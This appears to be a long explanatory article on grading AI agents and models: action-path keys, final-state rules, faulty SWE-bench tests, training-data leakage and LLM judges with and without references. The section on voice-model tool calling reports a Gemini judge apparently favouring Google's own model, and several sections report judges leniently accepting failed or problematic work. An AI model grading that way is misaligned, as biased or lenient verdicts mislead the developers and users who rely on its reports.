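Suppose the task is to show all the smartphones in a shop, and the recorded path is to click "Products", click "Electronics" and apply the "Smartphones" filter. An agent that types "smartphones" into the search box may reach the same list but score 0. In Shahnovsky and Dror's own example, an agent that takes all three steps scores 3/3, even though it also takes unnecessary ones and then clicks "Back", which would normally undo the filter.

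They compared two agents built on GPT-4o-mini. One chose each step after looking at the page, and the other wrote a full plan before it started. Even in successful runs, the step-by-step agent took only 89% of the human steps on average, and the planning agent took 63%. A key that required the recorded path would therefore have failed many runs that reached the goal. (The study's success rates are less dependable. They are 38% and 36% overall but no higher than 13% on any of the five groups of sites, and an average can't be higher than all of its parts.)

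Recorded paths are more useful for measuring efficiency. People needed an average of 7.9 steps per task, compared with 15.0 for the step-by-step agent and 20.2 for the planning agent.

A looser version lists subgoals instead of clicks. Gan, He and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Web Agent Evaluation on WebArena-Lite*, split each task into a few conditions that a reviewer can verify, and after every step they calculate

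progress = subgoals verified so far / all subgoals

An agent gets credit for meeting a subgoal by any route, and loses that credit if it overwrites a valid entry or leaves the right page. The credit shows whether a failed run was nearly finished or never got started, but someone still has to write the subgoals for every task.

### Checks of the final state or answer

Most agent benchmarks check only the outcome, not the steps the agent took. WebArena compares the agent's answer with a stored string, checks the URL of the page where the agent stopped, or runs a small program that reads the state of the site. If the task were to cancel a booking, the program could check that the booking's status was "cancelled".

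Lù and colleagues measured how often rules like these match human judgments. They ran agents based on GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5-VL on 351 tasks from five benchmarks, which produced 1,302 trajectories. Llama can't read images, so they left it out of the visual tasks. Six experts reviewed the screenshots, actions and reasoning, and marked whether the agent had succeeded, done anything that could cause side effects, or repeated itself without making progress. A second expert marked the GPT-4o agent's WebArena runs and agreed with the first on success 89.3% of the time.

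The official rules had a precision of 83.8% but a recall of only 55.9%, so they missed almost half of the real successes. The number of successes they report, as a share of the true number, is

recall / precision = 0.559 / 0.838 = 0.67

so a benchmark that uses them reports about two-thirds of the successes. The table applies the same calculation to some of the 12 LLM judges in the study, none of which had a reference. The last three columns show what each grader would do for every 100 real successes.

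| Grader | Precision | Recall | Successes accepted | Failures accepted | Total reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official rules | 83.8% | 55.9% | 56 | 11 | 67 |
| GPT-4o | 69.8% | 83.1% | 83 | 36 | 119 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 68.8% | 81.6% | 82 | 37 | 119 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 64.3% | 89.8% | 90 | 50 | 140 |
| NNetNav, an earlier judge | 52.5% | 82.4% | 82 | 75 | 157 |

No judge reached 70% precision, so more than three in ten of the runs each one accepted were failures. The judges were even worse at spotting side effects. When one based on GPT-4o mini flagged a run for side effects, it was right only about 7% of the time.

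Some of the rules' errors are familiar string-matching errors. One WebArena task asked for the national park closest to the largest city in Maine. An agent replied in a full sentence that the closest park to Portland is Acadia National Park, and the rule rejected the reply because only the exact string "Acadia National Park" was accepted.

As with questions, the scores become misleading when the key's coverage differs between models. These are the success rates on WebArena, in percent:

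| Agent's model | Experts | Official rules | GPT-4o judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 55.1 | 30.8 | 64.1 |
| GPT-4o | 42.3 | 25.6 | 50.0 |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 33.3 | 29.5 | 52.6 |
| Llama 3.3 | 22.4 | 18.4 | 27.6 |

The rules counted 89% as many successes as the experts did for Qwen but only 56% as many for Claude, and they ranked Qwen above GPT-4o. The judge also ranked Qwen above GPT-4o, because it overrated Qwen most. The percentages imply about 78 tasks per model, so Qwen led by only three tasks under the rules, while GPT-4o led by seven according to the experts. On VisualWebArena, where tasks involve images, the rules gave Qwen and GPT-4o equal scores, although the experts put GPT-4o 14 points ahead.

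### How much do the rules miss with newer models?

Gan and colleagues ran GPT-5.5, a much newer model, on WebArena-Lite, a 165-task subset of WebArena. They gave it a memory aid that summarized its progress after each action, and tested it with and without written guidance, with a limit of 15 or 25 steps. Human reviewers then checked every run that the rules had rejected. The reviewers changed a verdict only if the record showed that the agent had met the request, and they didn't accept the model's own summary as proof.

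The review found 47 successes among 468 rejected runs, or 10%. Counting them raised the success rate by 5.5 to 8.5 points, depending on the setting, and the best setting went from 30.9% to 38.2%. In some of these runs the agent had given the right answer in the wrong format, and in others it had reached the right result but ended with an action that the rules didn't expect.

The corrections also changed the experiment's apparent result. Without the written guidance, the agent passed 49 tasks with a limit of 15 steps and only 43 with a limit of 25, as if allowing more steps had made it worse. After the review, the counts were 58 and 57.

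*How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) checked 150 rejected runs from five benchmarks. Two models, GPT-5.5 and a version of Claude Sonnet, reviewed all 150. Two groups of people then reviewed the 74 runs on which the models disagreed and 30 on which they agreed.

| Benchmark | What the key checks | Rejected runs reviewed | Actual successes | Broken tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
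| OSWorld | State of files and programs on a computer | 57 | 8 | 2 |
| WebArena | Answer, page address and state of the site | 23 | 5 | 0 |
| VisualWebArena | The same, with visual evidence | 23 | 3 | 0 |
| WorkArena | Records in an office system | 24 | 0 | 0 |
| AssistantBench | Answer to a question about the live web | 23 | 0 | 5 |
| All | | 150 | 16 (10.7%) | 7 (4.7%) |

A broken task is one that nobody could have completed. One OSWorld task was to report the battery percentage on a virtual machine that had no battery. In an AssistantBench task about restaurants, the search engine returned an error, and the agent then tried Google but got a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep automated programs out.

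In total, an estimated 15.3% of the verdicts were wrong (95% confidence interval: 10% to 22%). On the 104 runs that people reviewed, the share of wrong verdicts ranged from 8% to 20%, depending on which model or group of people did the marking. Without the screenshots, GPT-5.5 found 8 missed successes instead of 14, and Claude found 6 instead of 10. A benchmark's errors are therefore harder to find if it saves only the agent's text and actions.

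An error rate of 10% among rejections is compatible with a recall of 55.9%, though it may look much better. Suppose agents make 100 attempts and 30 succeed. With the precision and recall from AgentRewardBench, the rules accept 17 of the successes and 3 of the failures, and reject the other 80 runs. Those 80 include 13 successes, which are 44% of all successes but only 16% of the rejections. Both reviews fit this pattern, and 93 of the 150 runs that Dong and colleagues checked came from AgentRewardBench.

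Both teams reviewed only rejected runs, so neither study can show how often rules accept failures. A rule can accept a failure when an earlier run has left the site in the state that the key checks for. If one agent has already subscribed to a forum, the next agent can pass a task to subscribe without doing anything. *Routing Is Least Learnable Where It Is Most Valuable* (2026), a study of web agents, found six false successes of this kind, and removing them reversed one of its conclusions. Resetting the site before every run would prevent this.

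### Software tests

For programming tasks, the key is usually a set of tests that run the submitted code. SWE-bench, released in 2023, takes its tasks from real bug reports and feature requests in 12 open-source Python projects. An agent receives the report and the code as it was before the fix, and has to change the code without seeing the tests, which come from the project's own fix. Some tests fail on the old code and should pass once the problem is solved. Others pass both before and after the fix, and show whether a change has broken something else. A submission counts as correct only if it passes both sets.

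Tests can accept any number of solutions, as long as they check what the program does. But the project's developers wrote the tests to go with one particular fix and had no reason to allow for others. One SWE-bench test requires a warning with the exact wording that the developers settled on while discussing their fix. The issue report doesn't mention a warning, so an agent would have to guess both that one is needed and how to word it.

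OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes an effort to remove such tasks. The company hired 93 software developers to screen 1,699 of the tasks, with three people labeling each one. They rated how unclear the description was and how likely the tests were to reject valid solutions, each on a scale from 0 to 3. OpenAI removed a task if any of the three gave it a 2 or 3 or reported another major problem. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for unfair tests and 38.3% for unclear descriptions, and OpenAI removed 68.3% in total. It selected 500 of the remaining tasks for SWE-bench Verified.

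GPT-4o's score rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. The new benchmark has more easy tasks, but average scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, as expected if the screening removed impossible tasks.

That screening involved about 5,100 labels and still missed many faults. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reported a second audit. It covered the 138 problems that o3, one of the company's earlier models, did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem, and another team checked every fault they reported. They found material faults in 59.4% of the 138 problems:

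| Fault | Share of the 138 | Problems (approx.) |
|---|---|---|
| Tests too narrow: they require details of one particular solution | 35.5% | 49 |
| Tests too wide: they check for things the description doesn't ask for | 18.8% | 26 |
| Other faults | 5.1% | 7 |
| Total | 59.4% | 82 |

An example of a narrow test comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code. It includes pyreverse, a program that draws diagrams of the classes in a project. A user complained that pyreverse ignored type hints, the notes that state what kind of value a variable holds. The user wanted the diagram to show that a variable called "a" was a string.

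The developers who fixed this wrote a new function called `get_annotation`, which their test file imports by name. That name doesn't appear in the report. Suppose an agent writes a function that reads the type hints correctly but calls it `read_type_hint`. When the grading script loads the test file, Python can't find `get_annotation` and stops with an import error. None of the tests in that file run, so the submission fails without its diagram being checked.

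A problem from sympy, a mathematics library, shows the opposite fault. The developers fixed three bugs in one function at the same time, and their tests cover all three, but the task description mentions only one. Models often fixed that bug correctly and then failed the tests for the other two.

The 59.4% applies only to the problems that o3 often failed. The 82 faulty problems make up 16.4% of the full 500, and there may be more, since the engineers didn't audit the other 362. But o3 solved those consistently, so its solutions at least pass their tests. A model that solved every sound problem and none of the 82 faulty ones would score 83.6%. The best published score at the time was 80.9%, up from 74.9% six months earlier, so there was little room left for real improvement.

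### How leaked solutions help models pass flawed tests

Models do solve some of the faulty problems, sometimes through leakage. The 12 projects are public, including their fixes and release notes. Developers train language models on large amounts of public code, so a model may have seen the solution before the test.

This matters most when the tests are narrow. A skilled programmer who has only the report can't reasonably know that the new function must be called `get_annotation`. A model that can recall the published fix can use that name and pass. The test then rewards memory and rejects correct work that uses other names.

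OpenAI noticed this when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of them, from the web framework Django, require a parameter called `edit_only`, which isn't an explicit requirement in the description. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the possibility that such a parameter might have been added around version 4.1 or 4.2, and Django had introduced it in 4.1.

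To see how common such knowledge was, OpenAI had GPT-5 question a chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each problem over 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment from one fix word for word, and Gemini 3 Flash recited details of one problem's text and solution when given only its identification number. GPT-5 could see the solutions and could have given them away, but a second model checked the strongest cases for this. OpenAI doesn't report how many of the 500 solutions each model could reproduce, so readers can't subtract the effect of leakage from the scores.

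The company stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified and recommended SWE-bench Pro, where it found fewer and milder cases of leakage. Keeping tasks private makes leakage less likely, but then outside researchers can't check the key for faults. An agent with web access can also find a published solution during the test, even if the solution wasn't in its training data, so evaluators have to control which sites the agent can reach.

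### The case for keeping rules and tests

The strongest argument for rules is that they seldom accept failures. For every 100 real successes in AgentRewardBench, the official rules accepted 11 failed runs and the most precise judge accepted 36. That difference matters when developers train a new agent on accepted runs, because wrong acceptances harm training more than wrong rejections do. The same is true of answer checkers in mathematics.

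The advantage varies by benchmark. The rules' precision was 100% on WorkArena, where a script reads specific fields in office records. On AssistantBench it was only 25%, compared with 87.5% for the judge based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Agents rarely succeed on AssistantBench, so those two figures probably depend on a handful of runs.

Judges have also improved. *WebRetriever* (Dong, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 800 live websites, where rules would need constant updating because pages keep changing. Its judge, based on Claude Sonnet 4.5, is given the task, the agent's actions, the final screenshot and the requests the browser sent to the site. Those requests can show, for example, which dates the agent actually entered in a filter. The judge's verdicts matched people's on 91.2% of runs, compared with 81.0% for the best earlier method using the same model.

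That is a large improvement, but most runs failed, so a grader that rejected everything would have agreed with people on 70% to 78% of them. The new judge also reported too many successes. On the basic navigation tasks, it accepted 23.6% of runs while people accepted 21.1%, so its wrong acceptances outnumbered its wrong rejections by 2.5 percentage points. If its 8.8% error rate also applied to these tasks, wrong acceptances were about 5.7% of all runs, or nearly a quarter of the runs it accepted. The rules in AgentRewardBench did better, with 16% of their acceptances wrong, though on different tasks. The company that built the new judge also did the testing.

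Rules and tests also have the advantage that people can repair them. When a rule grades an answer incorrectly, someone can fix the line responsible, and the correction applies to every model tested afterward. The rule for the Maine question could check whether the answer contains the park's name. The pylint task could state the name of the function, or its test could inspect the finished diagram. For sympy, the benchmark could drop the tests for the two bugs that the description leaves out. In 2025, another team went through WebArena task by task to make this kind of correction.

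SWE-bench Verified shows how much work repair can take. Three developers had already approved each of the 138 problems in the second audit, which still needed at least 828 reviews. The first reviewers had to imagine which other solutions a test might reject. By 2026, OpenAI could start from the problems that a strong model kept failing, which made the faults easier to find.

Repairing a check can also make it too lenient. If a task tells the agent to build a part with a particular design tool, a check of only the finished file will pass an agent that used a different tool. Dong, Ma and colleagues therefore advise benchmark developers to test every check on examples that should fail as well as on valid alternatives.

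A practical compromise is to trust the rules when they accept a run and review the runs they reject. Gan and colleagues had people do these reviews, and it took about ten to find each successful run that the rules had rejected. People have fewer runs to review if models check the rejected runs first and leave them only the doubtful cases.

### Work that no script can check

All of these keys depend on someone being able to say in advance what counts as success. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) argue that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure. They work at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and is best known for tracking the length of the tasks models can complete, measured by how long those tasks take people.

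METR's November 2026 update added longer tasks and some that depend on judgment. In one task, models had to design new AI evaluations. METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes a report in MIT Technology Review. In another task, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

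A script can confirm that a design exists and that its code runs, but not that researchers would learn anything worth knowing from the results. Experts have to read each design, and they may disagree about what counts as useful. The way developers train models may also widen the difference between tasks that a program can check and tasks that need expert judgment. Reinforcement learning has produced large gains in coding and mathematics, where a program can check the result, but it is harder to use where success is vague or takes months to confirm. Models have therefore practiced most on the tasks that are easiest to score, and high scores on those tasks may be weak evidence of how well the same models choose a research direction.

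## Can an LLM judge do without a reference?

Experts who can assess a research design are scarce, so developers often ask an LLM to judge designs instead. The abilities the judge needs depend largely on whether its prompt contains a reference answer.

*No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) uses a question about Abigail, who leases telephones for her sales staff for two years from April 1, 2023. She pays $3,000 at the start, $9,000 on March 31, 2024 and $9,000 a year later. Under the accounting rule for low-value leases, she spreads the total of $21,000 evenly over the two years. Nine months of the lease fall in 2023, so her expense for that year is $7,875. A model might answer "$3,000" because that is what Abigail paid in 2023.

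In shortened form, the researchers' two prompts for a judge are:

- **Reference-guided:** You will see a question, a reference answer and an assistant's answer. The reference answer is always correct. Compare the two answers, then rule whether the assistant's is correct.
- **Unaided:** You will see a question and an assistant's answer. Identify any mistakes, then rule whether the answer is correct.

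The reference-guided judge only has to compare $3,000 with $7,875. It can also accept $7,875 in any wording, but any fault in the key can make its grading wrong. MT-Bench, the benchmark that Zheng and colleagues introduced with their study of judges, includes a question about the area of a triangle with corners at (0, 0), (−1, 1) and (3, 3). GPT-4 wrote the reference answer, which is 0 because of a sign error. The area is 3, so a judge that relies on the reference will reject the right answer. Krumdick and colleagues checked the 40 mathematics and reasoning questions in MT-Bench and found that 15 references had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. A missing or outdated reference also leads the judge to reject right answers.

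An unaided judge doesn't rely on a key that could be incomplete or out of date, so it can credit a sound suggestion that nobody thought of in advance. But it has to supply the lease rule and do the calculation itself. If it also treats the payment as the expense, it will accept $3,000 and reject $7,875.

### How well do judges compare answers?

When the reference is sound, even modest models compare answers well. *DAFE* (Badshah and Sajjad, 2025) uses two open models, Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 70B, to compare each answer with its reference, and GPT-3.5 breaks the tie only when they disagree. The method, also known as CLEV, always gives the same verdict as a majority vote of all three models, because a third vote can't overturn two that agree.

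Suppose each judge is wrong on 5% of answers, and their errors are independent. The first two then disagree on 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 = 9.5% of answers, so the third has little to do. The final verdict is wrong if both of the first two are wrong, or if they disagree and the third is wrong:

0.05² + 0.095 × 0.05 = 0.7%

The table shows Cohen's kappa with the majority verdict of three human graders. Each range covers answers from four models.

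| Dataset | Containment | Mistral 7B alone | Llama 3.1 70B alone | Two judges plus tiebreaker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | 0.52–0.60 | 0.85–0.89 | 0.89–0.94 | 0.91–0.97 |
| HotpotQA | 0.55–0.61 | 0.83–0.94 | 0.88–0.95 | 0.95–0.99 |
| NQ-Open | 0.37–0.48 | 0.74–0.84 | 0.83–0.88 | 0.91–0.96 |
| TriviaQA | 0.28–0.47 | 0.30–0.47 | 0.55–0.76 | 0.68–0.85 |

Kappa is lower on TriviaQA partly because nearly all the verdicts there fall in one class.

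These figures are excellent, but they measure how well the judges compare answers with the references, not how well they recognize true answers. The human graders also saw the references and marked answers by whether they agreed with them. If the reference for Mexico's largest ethnic group is "K'iche", the human graders and the LLM judges can all agree on a wrong verdict. Voting removes mistakes that only one judge makes, but it can't correct a wrong reference, because all three judges use the same one.

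### What if the judge disagrees with the reference?

A reference-guided judge also has its own knowledge, which may conflict with the key. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) created such conflicts by replacing the reference for each question, drawn from four datasets, with a false one. Some replacements were plausible, such as one famous goalkeeper for another. Others were random answers of the same type, so a question about a goalkeeper might get the name of someone who never played football.

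For each question, the researchers prepared one answer that matched the original reference and one that matched the false one. A judge that follows its instructions should accept whichever answer matches the reference in the prompt. Half the answers match, so a judge that rejected everything would score 50%. A judge that ignored the false reference and graded correctly from memory would score 0%. The table shows accuracy in percent for five of the 13 judges, with the original reference first and the false one second. SciQ contains science questions.

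| Judge | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible | FreshQA, random | FreshQA, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.0 → 36.2 | 92.0 → 78.8 | 96.5 → 70.3 | 98.8 → 97.4 |
| GPT-4o | 98.5 → 49.8 | 99.1 → 77.1 | 97.1 → 64.3 | 98.0 → 89.6 |
| Qwen3 30B | 98.6 → 49.3 | 91.7 → 72.6 | 98.1 → 69.7 | 98.9 → 97.2 |
| Qwen3 30B, with reasoning | 99.0 → 85.2 | 99.2 → 95.7 | 97.7 → 93.9 | 98.8 → 98.9 |
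| GPT-5 | 97.6 → 95.3 | 99.4 → 98.1 | 97.6 → 95.1 | 100.0 → 99.7 |

The most common error was to reject an answer that plainly matched the reference in the prompt. The judges' own knowledge seems to be the cause, since accuracy hardly fell when the researchers used a judge's own wrong answer as the false reference. Accuracy fell more when the false reference named a famous person than when it named an obscure one. Larger models did not follow the reference more reliably than smaller ones, and neither detailed instructions nor worked examples solved the problem.

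Lee and colleagues conclude that judges in general are vulnerable, but their results are less alarming for current practice. The biggest drops come from absurd references, which are rare in real answer keys. Outdated references are more like the plausible replacements, which lowered most judges' scores on FreshQA by two points or less. GPT-5 never lost more than three points on any dataset, and the version of Qwen3 that reasons before answering did much better than the one that doesn't.

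Whether a judge should obey a false reference is also debatable. Krumdick and colleagues ran a similar test but scored judges by their agreement with experts who had the true reference. Kappa was 0.46 with no reference and 0.50 with a random reference from another question, so the judges mostly ignored the random reference, and that did no harm. Lee and colleagues' test counts the same behavior as failure. When the reference was subtly wrong, Krumdick and colleagues found that kappa fell to 0.21, because the judges trusted it and rejected correct answers. GPT-4o sometimes overruled such a reference. In one case, it pointed out that the reference had swapped the definitions of an annuity and a retirement account, and it accepted the correct answer.

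Letting the judge overrule the reference helps when the key still lists China as the most populous country and a model answers "India". But after an editor updates the key to India, a judge with older training data may wrongly overrule it. Errors are easier to trace when the judge always follows the key, since someone can correct the reference and run the judge again. If the judge sometimes overrules the key, the score depends partly on the key and partly on what the judge learned in training, in unknown proportions. A safer design would have the judge give two verdicts, one on whether the answer matches the reference and one on whether the reference looks right. A person could then check the references it flags as doubtful.

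### How well do judges grade from memory?

To measure how much worse a judge does without a reference, Krumdick and colleagues collected 1,200 responses from six models. The models answered 160 business and finance questions, each of which took experts about an hour to write and verify, and the 40 MT-Bench questions with corrected references. Three people graded each response. The researchers dropped the 14% of responses on which the graders reached no clear verdict, leaving 1,036.

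Five of the models that had answered the questions then served as judges, so the researchers could separate the questions each judge had got right from those it had got wrong. The table gives kappa with the human verdicts.

| Judge | All questions, no reference | All questions, expert reference | Questions the judge got wrong, no reference | Questions the judge got wrong, expert reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
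| GPT-4o | 0.47 | 0.68 | 0.16 | 0.81 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.42 | 0.78 | 0.13 | 0.69 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.27 | 0.72 | 0.03 | 0.56 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.18 | 0.65 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.24 | 0.63 | 0.08 | 0.56 |

Qwen 2.5 7B, the smallest judge, agreed better with people when it had expert references (kappa 0.63) than GPT-4o did without them (0.47). Without a reference, judges did little better than chance on questions they had answered incorrectly themselves. On questions they had answered correctly, kappa ranged from 0.23 for Yi to 0.61 for Llama. The estimates for single judges are rough (±0.14 for GPT-4o on the questions it failed), and Yi did poorly on both groups, but every judge improved with an expert reference.

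Letting the judge write its own reference first doesn't solve the problem. In a second test, GPT-4o had to pick the correct response from a pair. On questions it could answer, its own reference raised kappa from 0.78 to 0.86. On questions it couldn't answer, the reference lowered kappa from 0.30 to 0.16, because the judge compared both responses with a wrong answer.

The experiment probably overstates the benefit of references somewhat. The human graders had the same references as the guided judges and were told to treat them as correct even if they spotted an error. Any mistake in a reference therefore pushed both groups toward the same verdict. The experts had verified the references, so mistakes should be rare, but some remain. In one published example, the question gives an appraised value of $550,750,000 and the reference answer uses $550,744,248.99, though the difference does not affect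 the result.

The judges are also old. A current model would answer many of these questions correctly and should grade them better. That helps less than it seems, because benchmark developers want questions that the best models still fail. On a new and difficult benchmark, an unaided judge is likely to be weakest on exactly the questions that separate the leading models. And without a key, nobody knows which questions those are. (SAGE's researchers use a judge that grades from memory as the baseline for one that can search.)

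A model can write the references, but developers still have to pay people to check them. Krumdick and colleagues took the questions that GPT-4o had answered correctly and used its human-checked answers as references. Kappa was 0.61, compared with 0.69 for expert-written references and 0.46 for none. In the invented budget for 200 exam questions, writing the answers took $20,000 of the $92,000, so using a model would save at most about a fifth. The saving is smaller in practice because someone has to write a reference wherever the model's answer fails the check. A model may also judge its own later responses more leniently when its own answers are the references.

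### Can a judge check the reasoning instead?

Even when a medical case has no agreed answer, a reader can still ask whether each step of an argument holds up. *Reference-Free Evaluation of Reasoning in Open-Ended Question Answering* (Kohli, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 40 real cases from pediatric urology. A small model, Qwen3-4B, recommended the next clinical step for each patient and explained why. Two physicians marked the 305 steps of these explanations. Steps counted as sound only if they were clearly correct and appropriate, so wrong, inconclusive and partly true steps all counted as problematic.

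Eight LLMs then judged each step without a reference. They accepted 82% to 99% of the sound steps, but they also accepted most of the problematic ones. Their specificity, the share of problematic steps they rejected, ranged from 0.04 to 0.43. (The paper's summary gives 0.41 as the upper end, but its results table has 0.434 for GPT-5.4-mini.) Qwen3-30B had the lowest specificity, accepting 139 of 145 problematic steps.

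Some of this leniency may come from the definition, since a judge that has to call a step correct or incorrect could reasonably accept a hedged statement that the physicians' scale counts as problematic. The study didn't test judges with a reference, so it can't show how much one would have helped. Still, a specificity of 0.04 is far too low for a judge meant to find steps a doctor should review.

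The researchers' alternative uses an LLM only for small, local questions and leaves the verdict to an algorithm:

1. Split the explanation into steps, with the patient's case as the starting point.
2. For each step, take small sets of earlier steps and ask an LLM how each set relates to it. The set may entail the step, make it plausible, contradict it or have no clear bearing on it.
3. Discard the sets that give no support, along with weak support from steps that are too far away.
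4. Work backward from each step to see whether its support leads all the way to the patient's case.

A step counts as supported if at least one set of earlier steps supports it and every step in that set is supported. Suppose step 4 depends on steps 2 and 3 together. Step 2 follows from the case, but nothing supports step 3. The method labels step 3 an "orphan", and step 4 is "unsupported" unless another set of supported steps leads to it.

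In one real explanation, the model recommended reassurance and no further imaging for a patient with a mild varicocele (enlarged veins in the scrotum) and a narrowed urinary opening. A physician objected that the next steps should include assessing the patient's urine stream and doing follow-up imaging. The audit flagged the recommendation because it found support for the statement that the varicocele was relevant, but none for the claims that led from there to reassurance.

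Kohli and colleagues report that the audit is more reliable than direct judging. Their main measure is balanced F1, the harmonic mean of the share of sound steps accepted and the share of problematic steps rejected. A coin toss would score 0.50. The published percentages imply 160 sound steps and 145 problematic ones, and the last column can be calculated from these counts.

| Method | Sound steps accepted | Problematic steps rejected | Balanced F1 | All verdicts correct |
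|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, direct | 95.6% | 4.1% | 0.08 | 52% |
| Qwen3-30B, audit | 59.4% | 51.0% | 0.55 | 55% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, direct | 95.0% | 20.7% | 0.34 | 60% |
| GPT-OSS-120B, audit | 52.5% | 64.1% | 0.58 | 58% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, direct | 81.9% | 43.4% | 0.57 | 64% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6, direct | 90.0% | 40.7% | 0.56 | 67% |

The audit's advantage over the best direct judges is tiny on balanced F1 and disappears on total accuracy. Mostly, it flags more steps, both sound and problematic. With GPT-OSS-120B, it flags 169 steps, of which 76 are sound, and misses 52 problematic ones. Claude flags 75, of which 16 are sound, but misses 86 problematic ones. A hospital that fears missed errors more than extra reviews might prefer the audit, but neither method is good enough to replace the reviews.

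The audit also tests only whether an explanation is coherent. If an early step follows plausibly from the case but is false, the audit can still mark the steps that depend on it as supported. On Olympiad mathematics, where a step usually either follows or doesn't, the best direct judge had a balanced F1 of 0.72, compared with 0.68 for the audit.

### Why do scores rise when the judge can't see the key?

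LLM judges give higher scores without a key than with one, which could mean that the unaided judges are lenient or that the key is too strict. In *From Text to Voice*, Laskar, Fu and colleagues (2026) compared judging with and without a key on tool calling, in which a model has to choose a software function, such as a hotel search, and fill in its arguments. They turned 313 written requests into speech and had voice models respond. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro then judged the responses, first with the reference call in the prompt and then without it. The table shows the average of the two judges' scores next to a rule-based score, which gives partial credit and so isn't strictly comparable.

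| Model | Rule-based score | Judges with the key | Judges without the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 70.4 | 80.4 | 85.1 |
| Qwen3-Omni | 60.4 | 77.4 | 83.6 |
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 59.2 | 69.6 | 76.6 |

All three models gained about five to seven points when the judges couldn't see the key, and their order stayed the same.

One example suggests that the key was too strict. A user asked about the capital of Jamaica, and the model answered Kingston and described the city accurately, which would have satisfied the user. Both judges accepted the reply when they didn't have the key but rejected it when they did, because the key's answer was a call to a search function.

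The same example can also support the claim that the judges were too lenient. The benchmark tests whether a model uses its tools, and a company may want its voice agent to look facts up even when the model knows them. Under the unaided prompt, the judges were supposed to accept a response if it used the right tool, or if it made no call because no tool was relevant. A search tool was available and relevant, so the reply arguably should have failed under those instructions, even though the judges hadn't seen the key.

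Another user asked for a hotel in Portland, and the model asked for dates and preferences before searching. The reference answer was to search immediately. Without seeing the reference, Gemini accepted the model's question and GPT-5 rejected it. The human reviewers agreed with Gemini. The reference does look too strict here, since most hotel searches need dates.

The scores also suggest favoritism, which an over-strict key can't easily explain. Without the key, Gemini 2.5 Pro's score for Google's voice model rose from 82.0 to 89.2, while GPT-5's score for the same model rose only from 78.8 to 81.1. The two judges' scores for Qwen3-Omni were within a point of each other both with and without the key. A reference seems to limit how much a judge can favor a related model.

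Laskar and colleagues had experts review 200 cases in which the two judges disagreed, and the experts preferred Gemini's verdict in 52% of them. This can't show whether the answer key was too strict. To find out, people would have to grade the responses whose verdict changed when the key was removed from the prompt and see whether most were acceptable.

Other evidence suggests that leniency is common. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) studied a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. GPT-5.4 graded the answers from 0 to 2 and was given the passages the chatbot had retrieved. Its average score for sticking to those passages was almost the same as people's (1.67 versus 1.63), with a kappa of 0.40. It was more generous than people about correctness (1.44 versus 1.24), and kappa was only 0.14. The passages are enough to check whether an answer sticks to them, but they may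 not contain everything a judge needs to check whether it is correct. Unaided judges of web agents were also lenient.

### When is an unaided judge good enough?

An LLM judge without a reference is easiest to defend when the text contains everything the judge needs and the standard is what readers prefer. The judge can tell whether a letter is polite, whether a summary is too long or which of two travel posts is more engaging. No reference could list every good travel post, and comparing posts with a single example would penalize originality. MT-Bench's standard procedure follows this division, giving the judge references for mathematics and reasoning but not for a blog post about a trip to Hawaii.

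A reference may add little, even in more technical work, when many answers are acceptable. *L2-Bench* (2026) tested judges on 48 language-teaching tasks for which people had marked each criterion. A plain prompt without a reference did better than one reference-guided prompt and worse than another. The better guided prompt asked for a classification, while the worse one asked for step-by-step reasoning first, so the form of the prompt mattered at least as much as the reference.

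Preference and correctness are hard to separate in practice. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (2024), which introduced the Arena-Hard benchmark, instructs the judge to choose the better of two answers. The judge must first write its own answer, then correct any mistakes in the other two and consider whether they are helpful, relevant and concise. This is harmless for a travel post, but for Abigail's lease the judge may wrongly answer $3,000 itself, and a clear, concise response with the same mistake could win. Developers can reduce this risk by having one judge grade the style without a reference and another grade the facts with one.

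Even when judging style, an LLM can favor longer answers or whichever answer comes first. Krumdick and colleagues deal with order by running each pair twice, with the answers reversed the second time, and counting a changed verdict as a tie. A sample of human labels can show whether other biases remain and help correct for them.

Choosing between research proposals requires predicting which project will teach researchers more, though it too may look like a matter of preference. In August 2026, Baig, Joren and Benton published *TASTE*, a test with 92 pairs of AI safety proposals. The best model chose the same proposal as the experts 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for humans. With only 92 pairs, 60% is barely distinguishable from chance. Newer models did no better when Sarah Wang reran the test in November 2026. Two scored near chance, and GPT-6.2 Astra scored below it. Developers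 who use a model to screen research ideas therefore have little reason to trust its choices, even if its explanations are persuasive.

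## Can evidence gathered at grading time replace the reference?

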